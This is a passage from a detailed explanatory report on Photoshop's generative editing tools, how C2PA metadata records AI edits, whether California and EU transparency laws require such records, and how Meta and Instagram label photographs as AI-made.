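Relight has a similar problem because its name is so close to that of the Light adjustment layer, which makes existing tones lighter or darker. Adobe says Relight lets the user add up to three light sources and change their position, colour, intensity and softness. In a portrait, the camera recorded only the light that was there, already mixed with the colour and shape of the skin. To show the face with a lamp on the left instead, software has to estimate where new highlights and shadows would fall. Cavling's imagined photographer, who improves the light in a portrait, could easily have been using Relight.

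Photoshop also has two noise reduction tools with nearly the same name. Adobe's list of generative features includes AI Denoise, a filter based on technology from the software company Topaz Labs, and its companion, AI Sharpen. It does not include the Denoise adjustment in Camera Raw, the part of Photoshop that opens unprocessed camera files. That omission alone means little, because the list has no separate entry for Camera Raw. But the list does cover Lightroom, Adobe's program for organising and developing photographs, which shares tools with Camera Raw, and there it includes generative removal and expansion but not Denoise. Camera Raw's Denoise is therefore probably non-generative by Adobe's definition, although it may still have to estimate detail hidden by noise.

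Generative Upscale's name indicates that it uses generative AI, but it could be mistaken for ordinary resizing because its purpose is to make a picture larger. Emerson College's *Adobe AI Tools and Features*, a guide for the college's users, shows it in Photoshop's Image menu, and the result appears on a new layer. Version 28.0 added a model called Firefly Upscaler 2, which Adobe says preserves faces and textures. The release notes also mention "face enhancement" as part of upscaling, which a news photographer should be especially wary of.

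Adobe's pages don't make clear whether Remove reflections uses generative AI. The function removes reflections from pictures shot through glass, such as a photograph of a politician through a car window. PSD Vault, a tutorial site, describes it as AI-powered but not generative, and Adobe's catalogue doesn't list it, which fits that description. PSD Vault also says it uses no credits, but that is weak evidence, since ordinary generative removal doesn't use any either. Adobe, however, says that it helps "generate a clearer result", and where a bright reflection has completely hidden the scene, any method would have to fill in what the camera missed.

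### What Photoshop 2026 already had

Relight, Generative restyle, Generative Recompose and the removal of related shadows and reflections are new in Photoshop 2027. Most of the other generative functions are older. Photoshop 2026 launched with AI Denoise, AI Sharpen and a Topaz version of Generative Upscale. It also introduced Harmonize, which changes an object's light and colour to match a new background. Later updates added Rotate Object, which turns a flat object to a new angle, and then Prompt to edit and Enhance edge.

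A contributing photographer who goes back to Photoshop 2026 therefore loses Relight, which is easily confused with ordinary correction, but keeps the Remove tool with its Auto mode. If Looram and Haner were worried mainly about that mode, going back would not solve the problem. They may instead have been concerned about one of the new functions, or about the way several now work together.

Photoshop's division into two views also slightly predates Photoshop 2027. The AI Assisted Editor became available to subscribers on 19 August 2026, as part of Photoshop 2026. It is a simplified screen with a box for typing instructions and a short row of tools. Adobe's *Use AI Assisted Editor* (2026) lists "Retouch and remove" and "Crop and expand" among them. "Crop and expand" puts cropping, which the Times allows, under the same button as expansion, which can add invented scenery beyond the edge of the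 frame.

Photoshop's traditional screen is now called the Pro Editor. When somebody switches to the AI Assisted Editor, Photoshop makes a flattened copy of the picture, with all the layers merged into one. Switching back adds the latest result as a new layer on top. Adobe says the original file and layers in the Pro Editor are unaffected, so a photographer who switched by mistake can delete the new layer and keep working.

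The Pro Editor contains all of Photoshop, including its generative tools, and Creative Bloq's *Adobe just added a brand new AI-assisted editor to Photoshop* notes that Prompt to edit works there as well. In November Adobe (2026) also expanded its Creative Agent, which carries out several editing steps on a user's behalf. A photographer who asks such an assistant to tidy a picture may not choose, or even see, which tool does each part of the work.

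Photographers can hide the AI Assisted Editor by unticking "Show AI Assisted Editor" in Photoshop's interface preferences. This removes the switch between the two views but does not change the mode of the Remove tool.

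## How does an AI record get into a photograph's file?

Photoshop can write an AI record when it exports a picture edited with a generative tool. The record is one entry in a package of signed metadata that follows the C2PA standard. Such a package can also show which camera took a picture and how an editor cropped it, so a photograph can carry C2PA metadata even if nobody used AI on it.

C2PA calls the package a manifest. *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, divides it into three parts. Assertions are separate statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture. The claim ties the assertions together, and the signature lets people check who issued the claim and whether anyone has changed it. The current version, 2.4, keeps this structure.

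Exporting a JPEG with a manifest works roughly like this:

1. The program writes its assertions, including a list of actions such as opening, cropping or editing the picture.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length, and stores the result as another assertion. It skips the part of the file reserved for the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself.
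3. It puts a hash of each assertion into the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number belonging to the signer. For Photoshop's automatic records, the signer is Adobe, not the photographer.
5. It embeds the manifest in the file.

Another program checks the file by recalculating the hashes and testing the signature. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, so the chance that an altered picture would match by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Changing a single pixel by one shade gives a completely different hash.

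The signature only helps if people know whose key made it. The standard identifies the key's owner with established technology, including X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use to prove their identity (C2PA, 2025). C2PA keeps a list of trusted bodies that issue such certificates to makers of cameras and software.

### Actions and source files

The list of actions is the part that most resembles an editing history. An older version of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, 2.2, includes standard names for cropping, resizing, changing the orientation and placing one picture inside another. "Edited" is a general name for changes that could affect a picture's meaning. "Enhanced" covers noise reduction and sharpening, which C2PA classes as non-editorial, though a photo editor might disagree if a noise reducer invents details such as eyelashes. "Unknown" means that something happened but the program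 can't specify what.

C2PA calls source files "ingredients." If a photographer opens a picture that already has a manifest, the program can keep the old manifest inside the new one, so the history accumulates. In an example from version 2.2, a photojournalist takes a picture with a C2PA camera, and a newspaper editor crops it and adds a vignette, which darkens the edges. The new manifest lists both edits and points back to the original photograph. A vignette added for effect would probably break the Times's rules, but the standard only provides a way to record edits.

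### What a valid record proves

Under C2PA's guiding principles, the specification should let people check that assertions about a file's origin belong to that file, have the correct form and are "free from tampering", without judging whether the information is good or bad. A valid record therefore proves that a particular signer issued these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. If Photoshop wrongly recorded that a photographer had used generative AI, the signature would still be valid, and it would protect the mistake from alteration.

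A valid record may also be incomplete. A program can declare that it has listed every action, but C2PA says that without this declaration, people may assume there were other edits. The time listed for each action is not a trusted timestamp, although the signature can have one.

Adobe can sign a manifest without being responsible for everything in it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes "created" assertions, which the standard attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which the program only passes on. A program might gather the camera model or GPS position from older metadata. If the camera recorded the wrong time or location, the signed manifest can preserve the error.

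Checks are also weaker for source files. A program can confirm that an earlier manifest is intact, but it can't recalculate the earlier picture's hash, because the edited file no longer contains that picture. A failed check on the final file doesn't show that anyone cheated. If a picture desk resizes a photograph with software that doesn't support C2PA, the hash no longer matches, even though the scene is unchanged.

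*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a white paper published in April 2026, calls C2PA a promising idea but argues that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence, because it could mislead users, platforms and policymakers. C2PA launched a conformance programme in late 2025 to help ensure that products handle provenance information accurately. The programme may catch badly made software, but a correctly made record can still omit context a reader needs.

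### The codes for generated and edited pictures

C2PA marks the use of generative AI with a field called the digital source type. Its values come mainly from a list kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. The table, based on the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide, gives the codes most relevant to news photographs, with an example for each.

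| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera recorded a real scene | A photograph straight from the camera |
| humanEdits | A person edited the picture with non-generative tools | Toning by hand |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm made a minor correction | Automatic contrast |
| compositeCapture | Somebody combined several pictures of real life | Two news photographs merged into one |
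| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | The picture combines AI-generated material with other material | Generated bricks over a dust spot |
| compositeSynthetic | At least one of several combined elements is synthetic | A generated car in a real street |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model generated the picture | A picture made from a text prompt |

When a contributing photographer repairs part of a real picture with a generative tool, the file should normally get the code compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for developers, defines this code as covering "augmentation, correction or enhancement" with a generative model. Only the code trainedAlgorithmicMedia means that AI made the whole picture.

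Take the street photograph with a speck of sensor dust on a brick wall. If the photographer repairs the spot with a generative tool, a simplified record might look like this:

```
{
  "actions": [
    {
      "action": "c2pa.opened",
      "source file": "street.jpg"
    },
    {
      "action": "c2pa.edited",
      "when": "2026-11-20T10:01:30Z",
      "softwareAgent": "Adobe Photoshop 28.0",
      "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",
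      "changes": "rectangle, 40 x 40 pixels"
    }
  ],
  "picture hash": "9f3c...a71e",
  "signed by": "Adobe"
}
```

The first action shows that the photographer started from an existing picture. The second gives the time, the program and the use of generative AI. The "changes" line shows that the edit affected only a rectangle of 1,600 pixels, or about 0.007 per cent of a 24-megapixel photograph.

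C2PA recommends recording which area of the photograph was changed where possible, so that a website could outline it for readers, but a record without this is still valid. Adobe's published list of what its automatic records may contain doesn't mention the area. Without it, repairing a dust spot and adding a bystander who wasn't there could produce nearly identical entries.

The white paper also contains an example that could lead developers to overstate AI's role in an edited picture. In one sample record, a program opens an existing picture and enhances it with generative AI, but the record labels that action trainedAlgorithmicMedia, the code for wholly generated pictures. A later sample, in which a program removes a tree from the background, uses the expected code, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia.

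The first sample may be defensible, because the code belongs to the action, not the whole file, and so might describe only the new material. A program that reads the full record can detect that somebody opened an existing picture first. But a website that only searches the file for trainedAlgorithmicMedia could treat a retouched photograph as a fabricated one, even though neither the photographer nor the signer meant to mislead anyone. The white paper's guidance is not binding, and Adobe's help pages don't give the exact code that Photoshop writes for a small repair.

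### The Times and the origins of the standard

The New York Times Company was working on this kind of metadata before C2PA existed. It helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative with Adobe and Twitter in 2019. According to Brinsa, the paper's research and development team used the initiative's work in 2021 to build a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera, through Photoshop, to publication.

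C2PA is a separate organisation that writes the technical standard. AgentWiki, a collaborative reference site and so a fairly weak source, dates C2PA's founding to February 2021 and lists Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as founding members. The Times is not on that list, but C2PA says the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, another effort to establish where media comes from, helped inform its specification.

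The metadata in the Times's prototype was meant to help show that a photograph was real. An automatic AI record can't do that for a photograph edited without generative AI, because Photoshop adds one only when somebody uses a generative tool. C2PA also describes adoption of its standard as "opt-in". It strongly encourages software makers to let creators and publishers control whether certain information goes into the file, but Adobe doesn't give photographers that choice over its automatic records.

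### Adobe's automatic records

Adobe introduced automatic AI records in August 2026. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026), files created or edited with generative AI before that release did not gain a record automatically, but files that already had C2PA metadata kept it.

Adobe says in a separate FAQ that the record may include the application, the generative model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole picture or only modified it. Adobe attaches this information in the background when someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool. The company says new transparency laws require the record, so users can't turn it off.

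The FAQ doesn't list the qualifying tools. Adobe's catalogue of generative features is a reasonable guide, but it has gaps, and Adobe doesn't say that every feature in it qualifies. A photographer who uses the Remove tool in Auto mode doesn't know whether Photoshop used generative AI or, if it did, whether that use qualifies.

Photoshop can also keep a fuller editing history, which photographers may choose to include. On Adobe's community forum, an experienced user called D Fosse explained that press photographers can use this history to document that their pictures are authentic, while tagging generative AI is compulsory. The history and the AI tag both use the C2PA format, and Photoshop calls the optional setting Content Credentials. Someone who switches that setting off could easily believe that exported files will have no C2PA metadata.

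### Tests and complaints about what triggers a record

Brinsa tested Photoshop 2027 with both credential settings in the preferences set to "None", using Generative Fill and then exporting the picture as a JPEG, a PNG and a WebP file. All three files had the AI record. Brinsa also found that Photoshop warned about the record only at export, after the edit was already in the picture.

The test is good evidence for Adobe's statement that users can't disable the record. It shows less about the order's main difficulty, because it used Generative Fill, which is openly generative. It doesn't show what happens when a photographer removes a dust spot with the Remove tool in Auto mode or makes an ordinary selection.

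Earlier versions behaved less predictably. In March 2026, a forum member called ThioJoe tried nearly the same thing, using Generative Fill and exporting with Content Credentials disabled, and found no credentials in the file. ThioJoe's post, a reply in *Will Content Credentials ever be optional?* (LiquidFractal, 2026), did not give a version number. Another forum user, whom Brinsa cites, reported that Photoshop 27.8 let people decline the record after a generative removal. Both results probably predate the August rollout, which may explain why they differ from Brinsa's.

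But compulsory records predate August 2026. In September 2023, Hunter Wade complained in *Forced Content Credentials on my Art* (2023) that Photoshop 25 had announced at export that it would add Content Credentials because the picture contained generative AI. The feature was turned off, and Wade said the image contained no such material. Wade also asked what gave "Adobe and The New York Times" the authority to mark artists' work, three years before the Times had its own worries about misleading AI records.

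Wade's opening post doesn't list the editing steps, so it's impossible to tell whether Photoshop made a mistake. A forum volunteer, davescm, suggested testing whether using AI and then deleting the result still led to a record. ThioJoe later provided some evidence that it could. In April 2026, ThioJoe deleted every layer of a document that had triggered the compulsory notice and replaced them with a blank white layer, but Photoshop still showed the notice.

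A blank white picture contains no generated scenery. According to D Fosse, the system only registers that somebody used AI at some point and doesn't analyse what is in the file. This fits the design of C2PA, whose manifests list actions. It also means that a photographer could try a generative repair, discard it and do the job by hand, and still end up with an AI record on a picture made entirely from what the camera captured.

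Fosse added that Photoshop can detect the use of AI because all generative processing takes place on Adobe's servers. That part of the explanation is out of date, because the Remove tool can now work without those servers.

Source files may explain some of the other complaints. LiquidFractal made digital art from a mockup, a ready-made design template, that used Smart Objects. Photoshop marked the result as made with Adobe Firefly, which LiquidFractal refuses to use. Another member, Stephen Marsh, asked whether the files inside the Smart Objects were free of AI. The thread doesn't settle this, but AI in those files would plausibly explain the label, because Adobe says that a file combining several sources keeps the history of each. According to Brinsa, the Photoshop 2026 interface also states that the program applies Content Credentials automatically when a user places a fully AI-generated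 image.

That explanation fits advertising and digital art better than news photographs, which rarely contain anything from another file. But in November 2026, a professional photographer reported that Instagram had begun labelling clients' pictures as AI-generated, although they came straight from camera files. When the photographer exported them, Photoshop 2026 displayed a notice that an AI-generated image had been used. Brinsa considers this the most troubling of the reports. If the account is complete, photographs made without AI were given a false AI record. But it is one user's account, and a forgotten edit or an imported element could also have caused the notice.

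Photoshop has also left out records it should have added. Adobe says in its release notes that it fixed a fault that omitted Content Credentials when people typed prompts in languages other than English or used non-English builds of the program. Non-English builds of versions 27.2 to 27.7 could produce files without them. Two photographers could have made the same generative edit in the same version and got different metadata because one used Photoshop in Spanish. Tests from that period that found no record are weaker evidence unless the tester reported the language as well as the version.

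Adobe fixed two related faults in later updates. One caused TIFF files, a format common in professional photography, to lose their content authenticity signing during editing. The other was a metadata conflict in signed images from Lightroom Classic. Adobe doesn't say whether that conflict left records out or produced misleading ones.

### Can a selection tool trigger a record?

If The Verge's remark about automated selection is correct, the risk for news photographers is much wider, because many of them select a face or a sky just to make it slightly lighter or darker. Adobe contradicts the remark in its FAQ, saying that only generative tools add a record automatically.

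An older list mostly supports Adobe. *AI Tool Guidelines* (2025), from the Canadian Association for Photographic Art (CAPA), sorts Photoshop functions by whether they add Content Credentials. It lists Generative Fill, Generative Expand and Generative Upscale as adding them, and the Spot Healing Brush, Denoise and Sky Replacement as not adding them. Adobe describes some of the tools in the second group as AI, so the dividing line at that time seems to have been generation rather than AI in general. But the list is from September 2025, nearly a year before Adobe's rollout, and the second group doesn't include automated selection.

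Sky Replacement shows why photographers shouldn't treat such a list as an ethical guide. CAPA allows it if the photographer also took the picture of the new sky. If a news photographer did this, the file might contain no AI record, but the published picture would show weather that wasn't there.

C2PA's design also supports Adobe's account. Selecting an area doesn't by itself create anything that needs a generative AI code. If the photographer then darkens that area, a program can record the change as an ordinary human edit. Even an automatic correction has its own code, algorithmicallyEnhanced, which doesn't imply generative AI.

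The Verge may have meant something slightly different. Enhance edge is generative, but a photographer could easily think of it as part of selecting. If the photographer chose to include a fuller editing history, it might also mention non-generative AI features. Either could put a record of AI editing in the metadata without contradicting Adobe's rule.

In their complaints, Wade, LiquidFractal and the photographer in Brinsa's article don't trace any AI record to an ordinary selection. Still, the faults in Adobe's release notes are a reason not to assume that Photoshop always follows Adobe's rule. Someone could easily test this in version 28.0 by opening a camera file that has no AI record, selecting a face automatically, brightening it with Curves, and inspecting the exported picture.

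## Does the law require the record?

Adobe says it attaches AI records automatically because of two laws, the California AI Transparency Act and the European Union's AI Act. This explanation holds for significant edits, because both laws now require a hidden, machine-readable record when somebody uses a generative tool to change what a picture shows. But both laws also have exceptions for small changes, which Adobe doesn't explain in its FAQ. The EU's exception covers removing sensor dust, but it is unclear whether California's does.

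### The California law

California passed the act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942 (SB 942) and amended it in 2025 with Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853). The original text, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, set a start date of 1 January 2026, but the first duties began on 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September, a third law, SB 1000, rewrote several of the rules and took effect at once, so earlier descriptions of the act are now partly wrong. Morrison Foerster's client alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes.

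The act applies to "covered providers", meaning those who create or code a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Until September it covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold. Adobe develops the Firefly models and offers them to the public in Photoshop, so it is almost certainly a covered provider.

Such a company must put a hidden record, called a "latent disclosure", in pictures, video and audio where technically feasible. The table compares California's requirements, as Morrison Foerster describes them, with what Adobe says its records may contain.

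| Required in California | On Adobe's list |
|---|---|
| Provider's name | Not listed, but Adobe signs the record |
| Name and version of the generative AI system | Generative model; version not mentioned |
| Date and time of creation or alteration | Date and time of generative AI use |
| Unique identifier | Unique content identifier |
| Whether the system created or altered the content | Whether AI generated the whole picture or modified it |
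| Not separately required | Application |

The two lists match closely, which supports Adobe's claim that it wrote its records to satisfy such laws. Even identifying the application may be required, since California could count Photoshop itself as the generative system. The law doesn't require the fuller editing history that photographers can choose to include.

Before SB 1000, it was unclear whether a retouched photograph needed a hidden record. That duty applied to content "created by" the provider's system, according to a legislative digest published by CalMatters. Another clause, which made providers offer an optional visible notice, applied to content "created or altered". Courts often assume that lawmakers who use different words in neighbouring clauses mean different things, so the hidden-record rule may not have covered altered photographs. But the hidden record had to give the time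 of "creation or alteration", which suggests that the rule did cover them.

Under SB 1000, the hidden record requirement now covers content that a generative system created or altered, "except by minor modification". SB 1000 also dropped the optional visible notice, so California doesn't require Adobe to offer photographers a label that readers can see.

A provider that breaks the act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A violation that lasted a year would cost $1.825 million. California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can bring cases.

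### The EU law

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also cover content that mixes human and AI work, so a camera photograph with an AI-generated patch can need a mark.

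Unlike California, the EU doesn't list what the record must contain. Providers don't have to keep a full history of the file, and the Commission says they should not process information about the file's creator for this purpose. A record written only for the EU could be much shorter than Adobe's.

Two exceptions matter to photographers. The first is for AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing", which the European Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. The second is for AI that doesn't substantially alter its input or the input's meaning. If one system can make both large and small changes, the Commission says the small ones don't need marking.

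The Commission's examples of exempt edits include:

- removing dust spots caused by a dirty lens or sensor, and red-eye caused by flash
- minor cropping, sharpening and colour correction
- reducing noise without changing the meaning
- filling in pixels to adapt a picture's proportions
- turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one.

A mark is needed when AI removes, replaces or inserts people or objects in a way that changes the content's meaning and substance. The Commission also lists substantial changes to a face, changes to a person's body shape or skin colour, and extreme changes of light or colour that alter the message. If Patrick Schneider had used generative AI to turn the firefighter's brownish-grey sky deep red, the picture might well have needed a mark under that last example.

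These exceptions are much looser than the Times's editing rules. A freelancer who widened a news picture with a strip of generated pavement, or coloured an old photograph, might not need an EU mark but would still break the paper's rules.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also published a code of practice on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary but will probably become an important reference point for showing compliance, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's.

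### When the duties began

The EU's marking rule took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as California's. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July, gave providers extra time for older systems. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

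Adobe seems to have acted early when it began adding automatic records in August. For a photograph retouched with an existing tool, the EU deadline was still four months away, and California's wording on altered pictures was unclear. A company with many programs to update might sensibly start before it had to, but in August the legal texts did not fully support the claim that "the law requires it."

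SB 1000 was already in force when Looram and Haner emailed the Times's freelancers in late November, and the EU's extra time has since run out. Both laws apply to generative systems regardless of the version of the program that contains them, so a photographer cannot avoid the laws by going back to Photoshop 2026.

### One small blemish

Suppose a contributing photographer takes a portrait of a mayor and uses generative AI in the Remove tool to erase a pimple. The Times forbids this in a news portrait, whether or not the file needs a record.

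EU law probably doesn't require the record. The Commission's examples don't mention pimples, but its exempt edits include "non-substantive edits for cosmetic and technical purposes", and erasing one pimple is hardly a substantial facial modification. The second exception has no condition against generating new content, so it could apply even if a lawyer argued that generating new skin isn't standard editing. The Commission also exempts dust removal, which always requires something to fill the gap. The exemption depends mainly on how the edit changes the picture's meaning, and less on how the software makes the new pixels.

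If the mark were a bruise and the portrait accompanied an article about an attack on the mayor, the photographer could erase the bruise with the same tool and change the same number of pixels, but the edit would remove evidence of the attack. The EU would then require the edited image to be marked.

Whether California requires a record depends on what counts as a "minor modification". Morrison Foerster gives cropping, resizing and changes to colour as examples. None of these replaces part of a picture with something new, so the safer reading is that removing the pimple needs a record. But the examples are not a complete list, and a lawyer could argue that a tiny repair matters less than a crop that cuts out half the scene. An analysis of an April 2026 draft, prepared for the California Legislature, did not include blemish removal in its list of minor modifications. That counts slightly against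 an exemption, though a draft is weak evidence of what the final law means.

The next table applies both laws to several edits, assuming the photographer makes each one with a generative tool. The entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are interpretations, since neither law names those edits.

| Edit | Record in California? | Record in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a person to a street scene | Yes | Yes |
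| Erasing a bruise from the victim of an attack | Probably | Yes |
| Erasing a pimple | Unclear, probably | Probably not |
| Filling a sensor dust spot | Unclear | No |
| Reducing noise without changing the meaning | Unclear | No |
| Widening a picture with more background | Probably | Not if the meaning stays the same |

### Does Adobe go further than it must?

If Photoshop adds a record to every generative repair, it does more than EU law requires for removing sensor dust, and probably for removing pimples. California law may require a record for all of these repairs. Adobe limits its automatic records to "qualifying" content, which could exclude minor repairs.

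Adobe has exempted some ordinary edits in another product, its marketing program Journey Optimizer. Cropping a stock photograph that has no record doesn't create one there, according to Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant*. But the exemption depends on whether generative AI was used, not on how small the edit was.

Adobe has good practical reasons to record all generative edits. Photoshop can detect that somebody replaced a patch of discoloured skin, but whether the patch was a pimple or evidence of an attack may depend on a caption that nobody has written yet. Mistakes can also be expensive, because the EU can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Under the exceptions, Adobe doesn't have to mark small edits, but it is allowed to.

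Unnecessary records do fit poorly with both laws. The Commission expects marking systems to distinguish AI-manipulated content accurately from other content. California requires providers to offer a free tool that checks whether their systems created or altered a file, and since SB 1000 that tool must disregard minor modifications. If Adobe's records make a dust repair look like any other generative edit, they don't help anyone make that distinction.

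Adobe has even less legal support when a photographer discards the generated material before exporting the picture. If current versions behave as Photoshop did in ThioJoe's experiment with a blank white layer, Adobe would be recording AI use in a finished file that contains nothing AI made or altered, which neither law plainly requires.

For significant edits, both laws support Adobe's decision not to let users turn the record off. California requires the hidden record to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible, and a setting that let users prevent the record from being made would defeat the purpose of that requirement.

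Adobe may even be doing too little to make the record last. Adobe warns in its Journey Optimizer documentation that extracting an image from a PDF may not preserve the C2PA metadata. The Commission treats metadata alone as a less robust method, sufficient only in narrow cases such as a car's built-in navigation system. Adobe may therefore need a second technique, such as an invisible watermark in the picture, but its labelling FAQ mentions only metadata.

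### What photographers and newspapers must do

Adobe, as the provider, is responsible for the hidden record. A contributing photographer who uses Photoshop doesn't have to write the record, and the Times doesn't have to add it to a file that arrives without it. If the Times offered the public its own image generator, it would become the provider of that system.

AB 853 adds duties for other businesses in California, but not for photographers. From January 2027, websites that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required disclosures. Rules for large online platforms begin in 2027 and rules for camera makers begin in 2028, according to TechInformed.

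The EU places a separate duty on "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI professionally. Under Article 50(4), they must disclose deep fakes, meaning AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The notice must be visible to people without special software, so a newspaper can't rely on Adobe's hidden record.

An AI record doesn't by itself mean that a photograph needs such a notice. The Commission says that cosmetic adjustments, colour correction and noise reduction may matter too little to make a picture a deep fake, so removing the mayor's pimple would probably not require a notice. Removing a passer-by can also be insignificant in some pictures, but the Commission warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images may mislead people.

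Under the AI Act, an image can be a deep fake even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. If a photographer left the Remove tool in Auto and it generated a convincing figure in a news scene, the result could be a deep fake even if nobody had noticed the figure. An editor's checks wouldn't remove the duty to disclose it, because the Act's exception for editorially reviewed content covers only text.

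It is less clear whether the Times or the freelancer would be the deployer. A company remains responsible when freelancers operate an AI system on its behalf and under its control, but it is not a deployer if it only commissions work and doesn't control whether or how the contractor uses AI. The Times does exercise control, but by forbidding generative AI, so a freelancer who used it anyway would have made that decision alone. That is a fairly strong argument for holding the freelancer responsible, though the guidelines don't address this situation. The duty still applies to a deployer outside the EU who foresees that people in the EU will see the picture, for example on a website open to the whole world.

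China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put hidden records in file metadata and to add visible labels to several kinds of generated content. Platforms must check uploaded files for those records, and people who post AI-generated content must declare it. A photographer who posts an AI-generated image on a Chinese platform would therefore have to disclose it personally. Neither California nor the EU imposes that duty for every AI-generated image.

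## What happens when a real photograph carries an AI label?

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), websites and apps that support the standard can read an AI record and display the file's history. But each company decides whether to show a label and how to word it. A contributing photographer who removes a speck of dust with a generative tool and posts the picture on three services could get a prominent notice on one, a line in a menu on another and nothing on the third.

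The record may also disappear as an image is passed along. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the old metadata, so somebody who wants to pass off an invented scene as real can easily remove the record. An honest photographer who doesn't know the record exists has no reason to remove it.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, introduced its label after a dispute about a video made without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up, and somebody appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the board agreed that the clip broke no rule, but recommended in February 2024 that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead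 people rather than remove it.

Meta began labelling more pictures, video and audio that May. It added the label when a user disclosed AI use or when its systems found a standard AI signal in the file's metadata. This didn't quite match the board's recommendation, because the board was concerned with media that could mislead, and such a signal shows only that somebody used AI.

Instagram's label read "Made with AI". Instagram did not require users to label AI-generated or altered images, but told them it would still add the label if its systems detected AI. Photographers soon found the label on real pictures after "tiny edits, including minor Photoshop tweaks", according to Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*.

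Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found Meta's AI label on his photograph of a basketball game. The label also appeared on a photograph from the Indian Premier League, a cricket tournament. Wccftech's *Photographers Are Upset, As Meta Messes Up Image Labeling* summarises a TechCrunch report of both cases. Souza told TechCrunch that a change to Adobe's cropping tool might have caused the problem, but nobody confirmed this.

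Meta's wording was inaccurate even where the AI signal was correct. C2PA has separate codes for a generated picture and one edited with AI, but Meta labeled both "Made with AI." Meta accepted the criticism and changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. "Our labels weren't matching what people expected and didn't give enough context," the company wrote, as quoted in McKay's *Meta Changes AI Labels to Clear Up User Confusion*.

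Digital Camera World doubted that the new wording, "AI info", was any better for photographers. It no longer stated that AI had made the picture, which was a real improvement, but viewers still had to tap the label to learn what AI had done, and almost nobody did. In 29 days of October 2024, Meta counted more than a trillion views of the label on Instagram and just over 60 million actions, such as clicking to learn more, or roughly one action for every 17,000 views. On Facebook the rate was about one in 15,000.

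Meta counted a view each time the label appeared on a screen, so one person scrolling through a feed could add dozens of views without noticing the label. The figures don't measure what people concluded from it, but they show that very few people tap through to an explanation, so the two or three visible words matter a great deal.

PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported that in September 2024 Meta changed its AI labels for the second time in three months. If Meta's systems detected that someone had only modified a picture with AI, the label would move from the post to the post's menu. Wholly generated pictures would keep a visible label, according to the company announcement quoted by My Mobile India.

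This change helped photographers much more than the new wording had. If Meta reads the file correctly, a news picture with a repaired dust spot gets no immediately visible notice. But the same applies to a real street scene with a convincing explosion added, since that is also a modified photograph. Meta reduced the number of honest pictures with alarming labels by accepting more deceptive pictures without visible ones.

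### How Instagram treats a photograph now

Meta's help page still described this division in 2026. Meta puts "AI info" on the post when a signal indicates that AI created the content, and in the options menu when a signal indicates that AI modified it. According to the page, edits that may leave a signal include changing an image's size or colour with an AI tool.

Instagram has not kept to this division reliably. In late summer 2026, users complained that it was putting an "AI Content" label on photographs after small edits, including background removal in the design program Canva, while leaving generated pictures unlabelled. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) suggests that Meta may be reacting to metadata or traces of processing instead of identifying generated content. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), a Spanish report from the same day, also describes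 Instagram labelling real photographs and missing synthetic ones.

These reports are based on users' complaints, so they don't show how often real photographs get AI labels. One possible cause is an editing program that gives a retouched picture the code for a fully generated one.

Meta already required people to label realistic AI video and audio. On 2 December 2026, a week after the news of the Times's order, it extended the requirement to still images. An image needs a label if someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, an article on a technology news site. Meta exempts posts with only minor AI edits, and gives beauty filters, background blur and colour correction as examples.

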